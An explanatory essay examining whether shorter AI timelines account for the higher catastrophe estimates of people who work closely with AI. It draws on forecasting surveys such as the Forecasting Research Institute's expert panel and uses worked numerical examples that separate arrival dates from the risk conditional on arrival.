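# Do shorter AI timelines explain why people close to the technology give higher estimates of catastrophe?

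## What does it mean to say that timelines explain higher risk estimates?

Some people who work closely with advanced AI give higher probabilities of an AI-caused catastrophe than outsiders and generalist forecasters do. One explanation is that they expect powerful AI to arrive sooner, and that this belief accounts for most of the difference, while a darker view of the technology itself accounts for less.

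Several well-known people give high estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Generalists tend to give lower estimates. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while generalists with strong forecasting records put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses that tournament.

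Working on AI does not determine a person's estimate, though. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, opens with estimates from two AI researchers, 99% from Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun. Any explanation has to be about average differences between groups, and it can be true of a group without being true of many of its members.

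### The people, the dates and the outcomes

*Technical engagement* means how closely someone works with or studies advanced AI. Studies measure it by occupation, publications, time spent on the question or knowledge of particular concepts, and the same person can score high on one measure and low on another. For example, an engineer who trains large models every day may never have read an argument about losing control of them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* measured knowledge of safety concepts and found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

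Worry about AI differs from engagement with it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard University, the audience's mean probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains part of the difference. The wording and answer format also differed.

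Forecasting studies usually sort people more crudely. A *domain expert* is a participant the organisers chose for knowledge of the subject. A *superforecaster* is a generalist with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, acknowledged in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that this record covers short time horizons.

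*Timelines* are a person's beliefs about when AI of a stated capability will arrive. People often boil them down to the year by which they think arrival 50% likely, though two people who name the same year may spread the rest of their probability very differently. The stated capability varies from study to study:

- *Transformative AI*, in the definition that McAleese (2022) quotes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, is AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
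- *High-level machine intelligence*, or HLMI, meant in a 2014 expert survey a machine able to do most human jobs no worse than an ordinary person does them. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance by 2040, McAleese reports.
- *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, has no agreed threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a system that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and calls timelines short if such a system comes before the end of this decade.

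The wording of a question can change forecast dates by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers' median estimates differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or the full automation of labour. The review also points out that experts have no track record on AGI, so nobody can check how well calibrated their dates are.

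In the forecasting studies, an *AI catastrophe* is an AI-caused event that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a report on the institute's standing panel of experts and superforecasters, uses that definition, and the 2022 tournament used the same threshold. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades, so perhaps no event in recorded history would meet this threshold. In the tournament, *extinction* meant a world population below 5,000. *Permanent human disempowerment* means that people lose control of their future for good, whether or not many of them die.

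One person can consistently give very different numbers for these outcomes. Extinction within a few years is also a catastrophe, so its probability has to be lower. A takeover by AI systems that left eight billion people alive but powerless would be disempowerment, but not catastrophe or extinction. A pandemic that killed a billion people with the help of AI, and from which society recovered, would count only as a catastrophe. Writers on the subject also use the term *existential catastrophe*, which includes extinction, irrecoverable collapse and some permanent dystopias, as *Extinction of the human species* explains. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers and rejects equating the term with extinction.

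The gap between groups also depends on which outcome they forecast. In 2022, the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause, not just AI, by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. For extinction from any cause, the figures in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* were 6% and 1%. With the same people and the same deadline, the experts' median was about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about six times theirs for extinction.

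Public estimates rarely distinguish these events. Hinton's range is for extinction, Amodei's 25% is for anything that goes very badly, and Axios describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe. The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in one question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A minority of high answers pulls the mean up, so comparing one group's mean with another group's median would show a gap even if both groups gave the same answers.

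### A chain and its rivals

According to the timelines explanation, technical engagement leads people to expect advanced AI sooner, which in turn leads them to give a higher probability of catastrophe. In statistical terms, timelines would be a *mediator*, a variable through which engagement affects risk estimates. The statistical methods known as *mediation analysis* estimate two parts of engagement's effect on risk estimates. The *indirect effect* is the part that occurs through timelines, and the *residual effect* is the part that remains among people with the same timelines.

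Timelines can explain most of the difference in risk estimates only if people close to the technology expect AGI much sooner than others do, and if expecting it sooner raises risk estimates substantially. If people close to the technology expected AGI in 2035 and everyone else expected it in 2036, the explanation would fail even if each year of delay made a real difference to the danger. It is also unclear whether closeness to the technology causes shorter timelines. Daily contact with new systems might shorten them, but people who expect great things from AI are also more likely to go into the field, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists that kind of selection among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

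The rival explanation is that engaging with the technology changes how dangerous people think it is. Someone who studies how models acquire goals, and how hard models are to inspect, might come to think advanced AI is more dangerous, no matter when it arrives. The finding that experts with little safety knowledge worry least fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with the possibility that people who already find the danger plausible choose to read about it.

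Timelines and risk estimates could also be correlated without either causing the other. In *Against a General Factor of Doom*, Heninger (2022) guesses that some people first decide how bad things look overall, then answer specific questions, including those about dates, to match. Heninger had no good evidence for this for AI. But if it is right, a correlation between early dates and high risk estimates would reflect people's general outlook and explain very little about why people close to the technology worry more.

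### Risk by a given date

A little notation keeps the explanations apart. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AGI x-risk timelines*, makes the basic split: there is the time until AGI, and there is the probability of doom given that AGI comes at that time. Let p(t) be the probability that advanced AI arrives in year t. Let r(t) be the *conditional risk*, the probability of catastrophe given that it arrives in that year. The risk by year T is then

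R(T) = Σ p(t) × r(t), summed over all arrival years t up to T.

A person's overall estimate of catastrophe can be calculated by multiplying, for each year t, the probability p(t) that advanced AI arrives that year by the risk r(t) of catastrophe if it does, then adding up the results. The p(t) are the person's timelines. If timelines explain the higher estimates, people close to the technology disagree with everyone else mainly about p(t). The rival explanation is that they disagree mainly about r(t).

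The formula leaves out catastrophes caused by AI that falls short of the milestone, and it leaves out more when the milestone is more demanding. A study that counts only machines able to do every human job, for example, will miss a good deal of possible harm from less capable AI. The formula also assumes that any catastrophe would follow the milestone soon enough to happen before T.

Timelines affect the sum in two ways. The first is the *exposure effect*, in which an earlier arrival raises the risk by a fixed date T because the world spends more of the time before T with advanced AI. Moving probability from arrival years after T to years before it increases the sum, even if r is the same in every year.

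How much exposure matters depends on the kind of danger. McAleese borrows a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom between step risks, which spike around a single event, and state risks, which accumulate for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. McAleese treats the creation of the first superintelligent system as a step risk. In that case, timing matters only in whether the step happens before T, and the extra 50 years of exposure from an arrival in 2035 rather than 2085 add nothing to the risk by 2100. If the danger accumulates, those years do add risk. With an invented hazard of 0.2% for every year after arrival, the risk by 2100 is about 12% for an arrival in 2035 and about 3% for an arrival in 2085. To include this in the formula, r would have to depend on T as well as on t.

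The *preparation effect* is that an earlier arrival raises the conditional risk, because less time remains to make systems safe. In the formula, r(t) slopes downward. In a very simple version, McAleese guesses that a superintelligent system created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Each further year of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend) lowers that risk by about one percentage point. The risk would then be 40% for an arrival in 2032 and 10% for an arrival in 2062, a fourfold difference from the date alone. McAleese calls these estimates very uncertain, and the straight-line decline is also a guess.

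There are reasons besides more alignment research to expect risk to fall as timelines lengthen. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that longer timelines give governments and philanthropists more years to put resources into preventing an AI takeover, and let society learn more before it needs the knowledge. Takeoff, the climb from AI that automates AI research to AI far beyond human ability, is also likely to be slower on longer timelines. That would help because many plans for staying in control rely on weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, and such plans work badly if capabilities jump suddenly. In written answers to a 2026 Forecasting Research Institute survey, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt.

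Risk could instead be higher if AI arrives later. Today's models gain a good understanding of human values by learning from human text, so a later kind of AI might be harder to make safe. Forethought finds this the most convincing counterargument, though it still judges takeover risk lower on longer timelines. McAleese adds the hardware overhang, in which cheap and plentiful computing lets many groups build a dangerous system, including groups that could not afford a safety team. If considerations like these outweighed the opposing ones, r(t) would rise with t, and people with short timelines would have a reason to worry less about any given arrival.

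### Two invented examples

In a hypothetical example, Ana thinks advanced AI is 90% likely to arrive by 2100 and, if it does, 10% likely to cause a catastrophe. Ben puts these probabilities at 60% and 2%. Neither thinks the year of arrival affects the danger. Multiplying each person's two probabilities gives a total risk of 9% for Ana and 1.2% for Ben, so her estimate is 7.5 times his.

That ratio is the product of a factor of 1.5 for arrival and a factor of 5 for conditional risk. On a log scale, where the factors add, the arrival factor, which reflects timelines, accounts for about 20% of the gap. If Ben adopted Ana's timelines but kept his view of the conditional risk, his estimate of catastrophe would rise from 1.2% to 1.8%.

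The comparison uses a log scale because the share of the gap due to timelines is then the same whichever person adopts the other's dates. In percentage points, the share depends on who changes. The gap is 7.8 points. If Ben adopts Ana's dates, it shrinks by 0.6 points, or about 8%. If Ana adopts Ben's dates, her estimate falls from 9% to 6%, and the gap shrinks by 3 points, or about 38%.

Carla and Dev, equally invented, agree completely about the danger. Both put the conditional risk at 20% if AI arrives before 2040 and at 5% if it arrives later. Carla gives 60% to arrival before 2040 and 30% to arrival between then and 2100. Dev gives 20% and 60%. Their totals are:

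- Carla: 60% × 20% + 30% × 5% = 13.5%
- Dev: 20% × 20% + 60% × 5% = 7%

Carla's estimate is nearly double Dev's, and timing alone makes the difference.

Suppose a survey asks Carla and Dev only two questions: how likely is advanced AI by 2100, and how likely is catastrophe if it arrives by then? If they answer consistently, Carla says 90% and 15%, and Dev says 80% and 8.75%. Splitting this gap the way we split Ana and Ben's would attribute about 18% of it to timelines and suggest that Carla and Dev disagree mostly about the danger, even though they agree about it. This happens because each person's answer to the second question is an average of r(t) over their own arrival dates, and Carla's dates fall where the danger is greatest. So a study that asks only about risk "given arrival by 2100" will understate the role of timelines whenever the people with earlier dates also think that earlier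 arrival is worse. Asking for the risk given arrival in one particular decade avoids the problem.

### What should happen as the horizon lengthens

Most studies report only totals, not the year-by-year beliefs behind them, but the formula still gives a test that needs only the totals. In the simplest case, two groups differ only in timing, and r is the same for both groups and for every year. R(T) is then r multiplied by the probability of arrival by T. Dividing the early group's estimate by the late group's cancels r and leaves the ratio of their arrival probabilities. That ratio can be large for a near date such as 2040. If both groups expect advanced AI eventually, both arrival probabilities rise towards 100% as T moves later, and the ratio falls towards 1.

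A preparation effect keeps the ratio between the two estimates from falling all the way to 1. Carla's estimate for 2040 is 12% and Dev's is 4%, a ratio of 3. By 2100 the ratio is 1.9. If they assign all their remaining probability to arrivals after 2100, at the same 5% risk, their estimates end at 14% and 8%, a ratio of 1.75. Once arrival is certain, each person's total is a weighted average of the same r(t), so the ratio can't exceed the highest value of r(t) divided by the lowest, which is 4 here.

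For Ana and Ben, by contrast, the ratio is 7.5 for 2100 and settles at 5 as the horizon moves further out, because they disagree about r by that factor. A ratio that falls steeply as the horizon lengthens therefore suggests a disagreement about timing, while one that holds steady or rises suggests a disagreement about the danger. A ratio that levels off somewhat above 1 could come from either preparation or a modest disagreement about r. The ratio can also stay high if one group thinks AGI may never come.

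The test works only if the outcome stays the same at every horizon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a concerned group and a sceptical group differed by roughly 20 percentage points on the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, but gave medians of 40% and 30% for severe harm from AI over the next thousand years. Their estimates were closer over the longer horizon, as we would expect if timelines explained the gap. However, the thousand-year question also covered a wider set of harms, including major population declines and very low well-being, so it is hard to say how much of the convergence comes from the longer horizon.

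A question that names no date in effect makes T infinite, so the exposure effect disappears and timelines can change the answer only through preparation. The 2023 question on extinction or disempowerment names no year, and Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* notes that a later survey of 1,580 researchers, with a figure of 10%, sets no date either. Where engaged people still give much higher answers to undated questions, an early arrival date can explain the difference only if they also believe that early arrival is considerably more dangerous.

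Testing the timelines explanation requires answering three questions. Do technically engaged people expect advanced AI sooner than other people do? Do people with shorter timelines give higher risk estimates? And among people with the same timelines, how much do the risk estimates of the technically engaged still differ from everyone else's?

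## Do people closer to frontier systems expect advanced AI sooner?

A good test would ask people who work at different distances from the technology the same questions about AI progress in the same weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute has run a survey that comes close to this since June 2025. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is monthly and is planned to last three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey's design and first three rounds.

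The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 researchers at think tanks and other policy organisations. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answer the same surveys.

Profession is only a rough guide to how closely someone works with advanced AI. Twenty of the 76 industry experts work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Another 21 come from other leading developers or heavily funded AI companies, and the organisers found most of the rest through publications and referrals. The policy group includes staff of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, and they may well follow the newest models more closely than many computer science professors do.

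### Jobs and forecasts

If closeness to the technology shortened timelines, industry staff should forecast faster progress than economists. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between the four kinds of expert. They compared each pair of professions on every forecast in which a higher or lower number clearly meant faster progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about 20.

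Most of the groups had only around 70 people, so a test like this could easily miss a modest difference. The comparisons also don't separate the 20 people at the five leading companies from everyone else in the industry group. Experts do disagree a great deal about how far AI will get, but their professions are little help in predicting their views. The top quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected less than 10%.

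The differences between experts and everyone else were larger. Superforecasters' answers were statistically indistinguishable from experts' in 69% of the forecasts, but superforecasters expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. For example, the median expert thought autonomous vehicles would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster thought 8%. Drug discovery was the exception. Superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to take 45% of those sales in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

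The public expected less progress than experts in 71% of cases. The median expert forecast that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public.

In 2025, experts expected the fastest progress of the three broad groups and the public the slowest, which is roughly what the timelines explanation requires. But most of these questions are about adoption. Someone who expects AGI in 2032 might still forecast few robotaxi trips in 2030 because regulators move slowly, so that forecast is weak evidence of their timelines.

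### AGI dates in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of LEAP's eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about AGI itself. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks.

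Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system exists. The median answer was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Panelists then gave a date, assuming this happens, and the median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The group with less technical engagement gave a date three years earlier. That difference is small compared with each person's own uncertainty. The median expert put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance on AGI by 2065, again assuming that it comes before 2100. The two groups therefore appear to agree.

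For each group, the yearly probabilities of AGI arriving, p(t), add up to 80% by 2100. If r, the risk given arrival, were the same for both groups and for every year, their estimates of catastrophe by 2100 would be equal. A preparation effect would make the superforecasters very slightly more worried than the experts. So if experts on this panel give higher probabilities of catastrophe than superforecasters do, their dates for AGI can't be the reason.

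This holds for the panel in 2026 and for a demanding definition of AGI. The domain experts in the 2022 tournament were different people, and they may have been further from superforecasters on dates. The forecasters also predicted when a panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be some years after it does. A footnote to the same results describes AGI as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a stricter test of skill but a looser one of breadth. These points make the year 2050 hard to interpret, but they matter less for comparing the two groups because both answered the same question.

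Answers to a question about the nearer future followed a similar order. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks a system can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. LEAP asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

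Superforecasters seem to have moved closer to experts within a year. In the summer of 2025 and again in this round, panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, roughly halving the gap between them. The public moved only from 7.18 to 7.25, so its gap with the experts grew.

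Experts expect faster progress than the public, but the public is less optimistic about AI's effects. In the same round, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. A negative effect is much milder than a catastrophe, but the public expected the slowest progress and was also the least hopeful about it.

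### Three scenarios for 2030

AGI in 2050 is a long way off, and people who work on frontier systems might differ from outsiders mainly about the next few years. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked about those years. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030:

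- *Slow*: AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student, handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- *Moderate*: AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
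- *Rapid*: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, outdoes every freelance software engineer and paralegal, and writes books of Pulitzer quality. Robots can help in any home or factory.

A capability counted only if an AI system could exercise it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. It didn't matter whether anyone had put the system to use. Respondents divided 100% among the scenarios according to which would fit best overall. The averages were:

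| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI industry and policy professionals | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The AI professionals gave the rapid scenario about two percentage points more than the economists did and two points less than the public did. Differences within each group were far larger. A quarter of the AI professionals gave the slow scenario 16.5% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

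Karger and colleagues combine industry and policy staff in most of their analyses, so these averages could hide a difference between people who build AI systems and people who study them from think tanks. The industry sample is also small and probably unusual. The researchers sent about 2,200 invitations, counting duplicates, to research and engineering staff at AI companies, and 30 people completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. An engineer who thinks the next three years will be decisive might not spend that long on a questionnaire, even at $100 an hour. But people with no interest in forecasting would also have declined, so it is hard to say which way the low response rate biases the result.

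In February 2026, LEAP gave its own panel a shorter version of the survey. The median probability of the rapid scenario was 23% among AI industry and policy professionals, 20% among economists and the public, and 15% among computer scientists and superforecasters. These results fit the timelines explanation somewhat better, since the industry and policy professionals gave the highest median, though most of them work in policy or outside the leading companies.

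The median economist gave the rapid scenario 20% in LEAP but 10% in the survey by Karger and colleagues. That ten-point gap is larger than the gap between any two groups within LEAP, which was at most eight points. LEAP's answers came later on average, after more AI progress, and its panel had a different make-up, both of which may have contributed. I would not base a theory about technical engagement on gaps as small as those within LEAP.

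### A question about votes

LEAP had used these scenarios in its first round, in 2025, and readers soon found a problem with the question. LEAP had asked what percentage of its panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. When Murphy and colleagues first released the results, in November 2025, they treated the answers as probabilities. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would match the slow one.

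A share of votes is not a probability. Imagine a panelist who thinks rapid progress is 25% likely. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 10% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway. The average share she should expect is

25% × 90% + 75% × 10% = 30%.

But the share she thinks most likely is 10%, because progress probably won't be rapid. She could defend either number as her forecast. If she misread the question as asking for her own probability, she would write 25%, which differs from both. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted to misreading it this way, and others probably did too.

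The institute corrected the wording that same month. In the corrected report, the average expert predicts that 23% of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The researchers also defended asking about votes, because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote provides a definite result for scoring the forecasts.

The flaw is less serious for comparisons between groups than for the headline figure, provided that all groups misread the question about equally often. It could still make the groups look more alike than they are. If everyone reasons like the imagined panelist, a ten-point difference in belief becomes an eight-point difference in the expected vote. The later survey may have the same weakness, since its respondents also judged which scenario a panel of experts would choose. Asking people for their own probability and asking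 separately about the vote would have avoided this problem.

Some people thought the slow scenario required implausibly fast progress and wanted a slower option, while others thought AI had already reached it. Two people with the same expectations for 2030 could therefore choose different scenarios if they disagree about what AI can do now.

### Pace and consequences

AI professionals stand out more for the consequences they expect from very capable AI than for expecting it soon. On average, they gave the rapid scenario almost the same probability as economists did. But when forecasters were asked to assume that scenario, the median AI professional predicted that American GDP would grow by 5.3% a year in the late 2040s, compared with 3.5% for the median economist and 4.0% for the median superforecaster.

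Karger and colleagues tried to measure how much of the disagreement comes from each source. Cunningham had argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about whether highly capable AI will arrive. To test this, the researchers fitted a probability distribution to each person's growth forecasts, both overall and for the rapid scenario. They merged the slow and moderate scenarios into one alternative, pooled everyone's distributions and split the total variance (a measure of spread) into four parts:

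- each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario;
- disagreement between people about growth within a scenario;
- uncertainty about which scenario will happen;
- disagreement between people about how likely each scenario is.

The paper's appendix illustrates this with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Averaged across scenarios, A expects growth of 4.4% and B expects about 2.8%. They disagree mainly about how likely rapid progress is, which accounts for 11% of the total variance, while disagreement about growth within scenarios accounts for 3%. The rest is uncertainty.

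In the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities accounted for 0.3% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within each scenario accounted for 16.1%. Nearly all the rest came from each person's own uncertainty. The AI professionals' forecasts showed the same pattern, with 0.5% and 14.3%.

Merging the slow and moderate scenarios probably understates disagreement about pace, because people disagreed most about the slow scenario. If one economist leans towards slow progress and another towards moderate progress, the method counts their difference as disagreement about economic effects. However, the economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were 2.0% and 2.6%, too close together for this to matter much. A rough calculation from the published quartiles suggests that separating the scenarios would shift one or two percent of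 the variance to pace, which would still explain much less of it than economic effects.

Karger and colleagues also worry that two people who assume "rapid" progress may be imagining different AI capabilities, because each scenario combines research, software, creative work and robotics. Some apparent disagreement about economics would then be disagreement about capabilities. They think the effect is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly made the same changes, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

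It would be tempting to conclude that pace matters little for estimates of catastrophe as well, but the calculation doesn't support that. Let q be a person's probability of the rapid scenario. The part of the variance due to disagreement about pace is

Var(q) × (average growth if rapid − average growth otherwise)².

This part can be small either because people agree about q or because the outcome barely changes with the scenario. A quarter of the economists put q at 6.7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more. But they expected even the rapid scenario to add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030, so their disagreement about pace had little effect on their growth forecasts.

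Estimates of catastrophe could follow a different pattern. Carla and Dev, the invented pair, agreed about the danger, but their estimates differed by a factor of nearly two only because they disagreed about timing. Still, the professions in this survey differed little in the probabilities they gave to rapid progress, so any effect of disagreement about pace on risk estimates should appear mostly within professions.

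### The heads of the laboratories

The people who run AI companies have given much earlier dates than any of these groups. In January 2025 Dario Amodei predicted AI systems broadly better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. That same month Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, thought AGI would probably come during the US presidential term ending in January 2029. Elon Musk said in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to exceed any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a longer estimate in August 2025 of five to ten years, possibly nearer five.

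Murphy and colleagues sum up the leaders' dates as 2026 to 2029, more than two decades before LEAP's median of 2050, and report that most of their experts reject timelines that short. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since none of the leaders' statements requires a system to beat strong professionals in every desk job at a limited price, as LEAP's definition does. In a larger survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited by Karger and colleagues, the median date for AI outperforming people at all tasks was 2047, close to LEAP's.

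Four executives are a poor sample of the people who train AI models. Someone who thought AGI was 50 years away would have less reason to found or lead a company that aims to build it. Company heads also need to persuade investors and recruits that something big will happen soon, and a bold date gets more attention than a wide range. They may be sincere, but we can't infer from their statements what the median engineer at their companies thinks.

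We can't infer it from the surveys either. LEAP began with 339 experts, of whom 20 came from five leading AI companies. Even if all 20 expected AGI by 2030, the experts' median would hardly move. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may miss the most extreme beliefs about rapid progress. The timelines explanation could therefore still be right about the few thousand people inside the leading laboratories, even though survey results for AI experts in general give it little support. If those people also give high probabilities of catastrophe, they could explain the impression that insiders are more worried.

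### Whose forecasts have held up

Short timelines would deserve more weight if the people who hold them had been better at predicting recent progress. One purpose of LEAP is to test whether they are better forecasters, but most of the questions in its first rounds are about 2030 or 2040, so they can't be scored yet.

One of the shorter-term questions gave early evidence of how accurate the forecasts were. In April and May 2026, panelists forecast the longest software task that any AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was an hour and a half. The median forecasts were 3.5 hours from superforecasters, 3.4 from experts and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. With more than seven months left in the year, that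 was already above the public's forecast and within 25 minutes of the other two.

All three groups therefore look too cautious. But their forecasts were only half an hour apart, so the result does little to show which group understands AI progress best. The question about eight-hour tasks will be more informative, because the medians are nine years apart. Going from about three hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half doublings, and the measure had just doubled in one release. The public's date of 2037 allows 11 years for this and already looks far too late. The superforecasters' 2028 looks more likely to be right than the experts' 2030, which would count against the assumption that working on AI makes people better at predicting it.

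Superforecasters earned the name mostly on geopolitical questions, and their skill may not extend to AI. In a small comparison, Murphy and colleagues found that members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies did not systematically expect more or less AI progress than those who had forecast badly.

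## Do forecasters think an earlier arrival is more dangerous?

People who disagree about when AI will arrive can disagree about risk for that reason only if they think the date affects the risk. The simplest way to test whether they do is to ask the same person to estimate the risk assuming slow progress, then assuming fast progress. Profession, temperament and general outlook can't explain a difference between the two answers, because they are the same for both.

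The Forecasting Research Institute did this in the ninth round of its expert panel, LEAP, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Panelists forecast the probability of an AI catastrophe under the slow scenario for 2030, in which AI is still a capable assistant, and under the rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans. The median expert's answers were:

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
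|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Experts' forecasts depend on the assumed pace of AI progress, more so for the worst outcomes than for ordinary harm. In the same round, the median expert predicted that Americans would report $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. That is an increase of about half, while the forecast risk of catastrophe by 2050 rises fivefold.

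Even assuming that AI will surpass people by 2030, the median expert puts the risk of catastrophe this century at only 10%. Someone who puts it at 30% must disagree with the median expert about more than how soon AI will surpass people.

### Where the factor of five comes from

Without assuming a scenario, experts put the risk at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). These figures fall between those for the slow and rapid scenarios, as overall estimates should. They can also be used to estimate roughly how much a change in timelines would matter.

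Take an imaginary expert who gives all the median answers and shares the average views of the AI professionals in Karger and colleagues' survey: 38% for slow progress, 46% for moderate and 16% for rapid. For this person's overall risk by 2050 to be 2%, the risk under moderate progress has to be about 1.8%:

38% × 1% + 46% × 1.8% + 16% × 5% ≈ 2%

If this expert raised the probability of the rapid scenario to 50% and split the rest evenly between the other two, the total would rise to 3.2%. This large change in the forecast of AI progress would raise the estimate by a factor of 1.6. This is only a rough calculation, because medians from different people don't have to add up the way one person's beliefs do.

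The factor of five between the slow and rapid scenarios could come from exposure or from preparation. If the danger came all at once, exposure alone could explain a ratio of 5 only if advanced AI had at most a 20% chance of arriving by 2100 under slow progress. That doesn't fit the median expert's 80% chance of AGI by 2100. Even if AGI were certain under moderate and rapid progress, the imaginary expert would need to give it about a 47% chance under slow progress to reach 80% overall. AGI by 2100 would then be at most about twice as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress, which leaves a factor of more than two that exposure doesn't explain.

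Having less time to prepare could explain why forecasters might see an earlier arrival as more dangerous, but so could a state risk, one that builds up over time. In the rapid scenario, half of the 10% risk comes after 2050, at least 20 years after AI has overtaken people, which would be odd if the risk came only from the transition itself (a pure step risk). Forecasters like round numbers, though, so the exact spacing of 1%, 5% and 10% may not mean much.

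### Conditional forecasts and causes

These forecasts don't show how much danger faster progress would cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of asking whether the economy will go down if the Democrats win the next election. A forecaster could correctly answer yes even if the election result did no damage, because a weak economy might help the Democrats win and then get weaker.

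Rapid AI progress might be associated with danger in the same way. A race between companies or countries would speed up AI and tempt developers to skimp on safety work, so some of the extra risk in a scenario of rapid progress would come from the race. If a cheap new training method caused the rapid progress instead, the extra risk could be smaller. Slow progress might also have alarming causes, such as a war that cut off the supply of chips.

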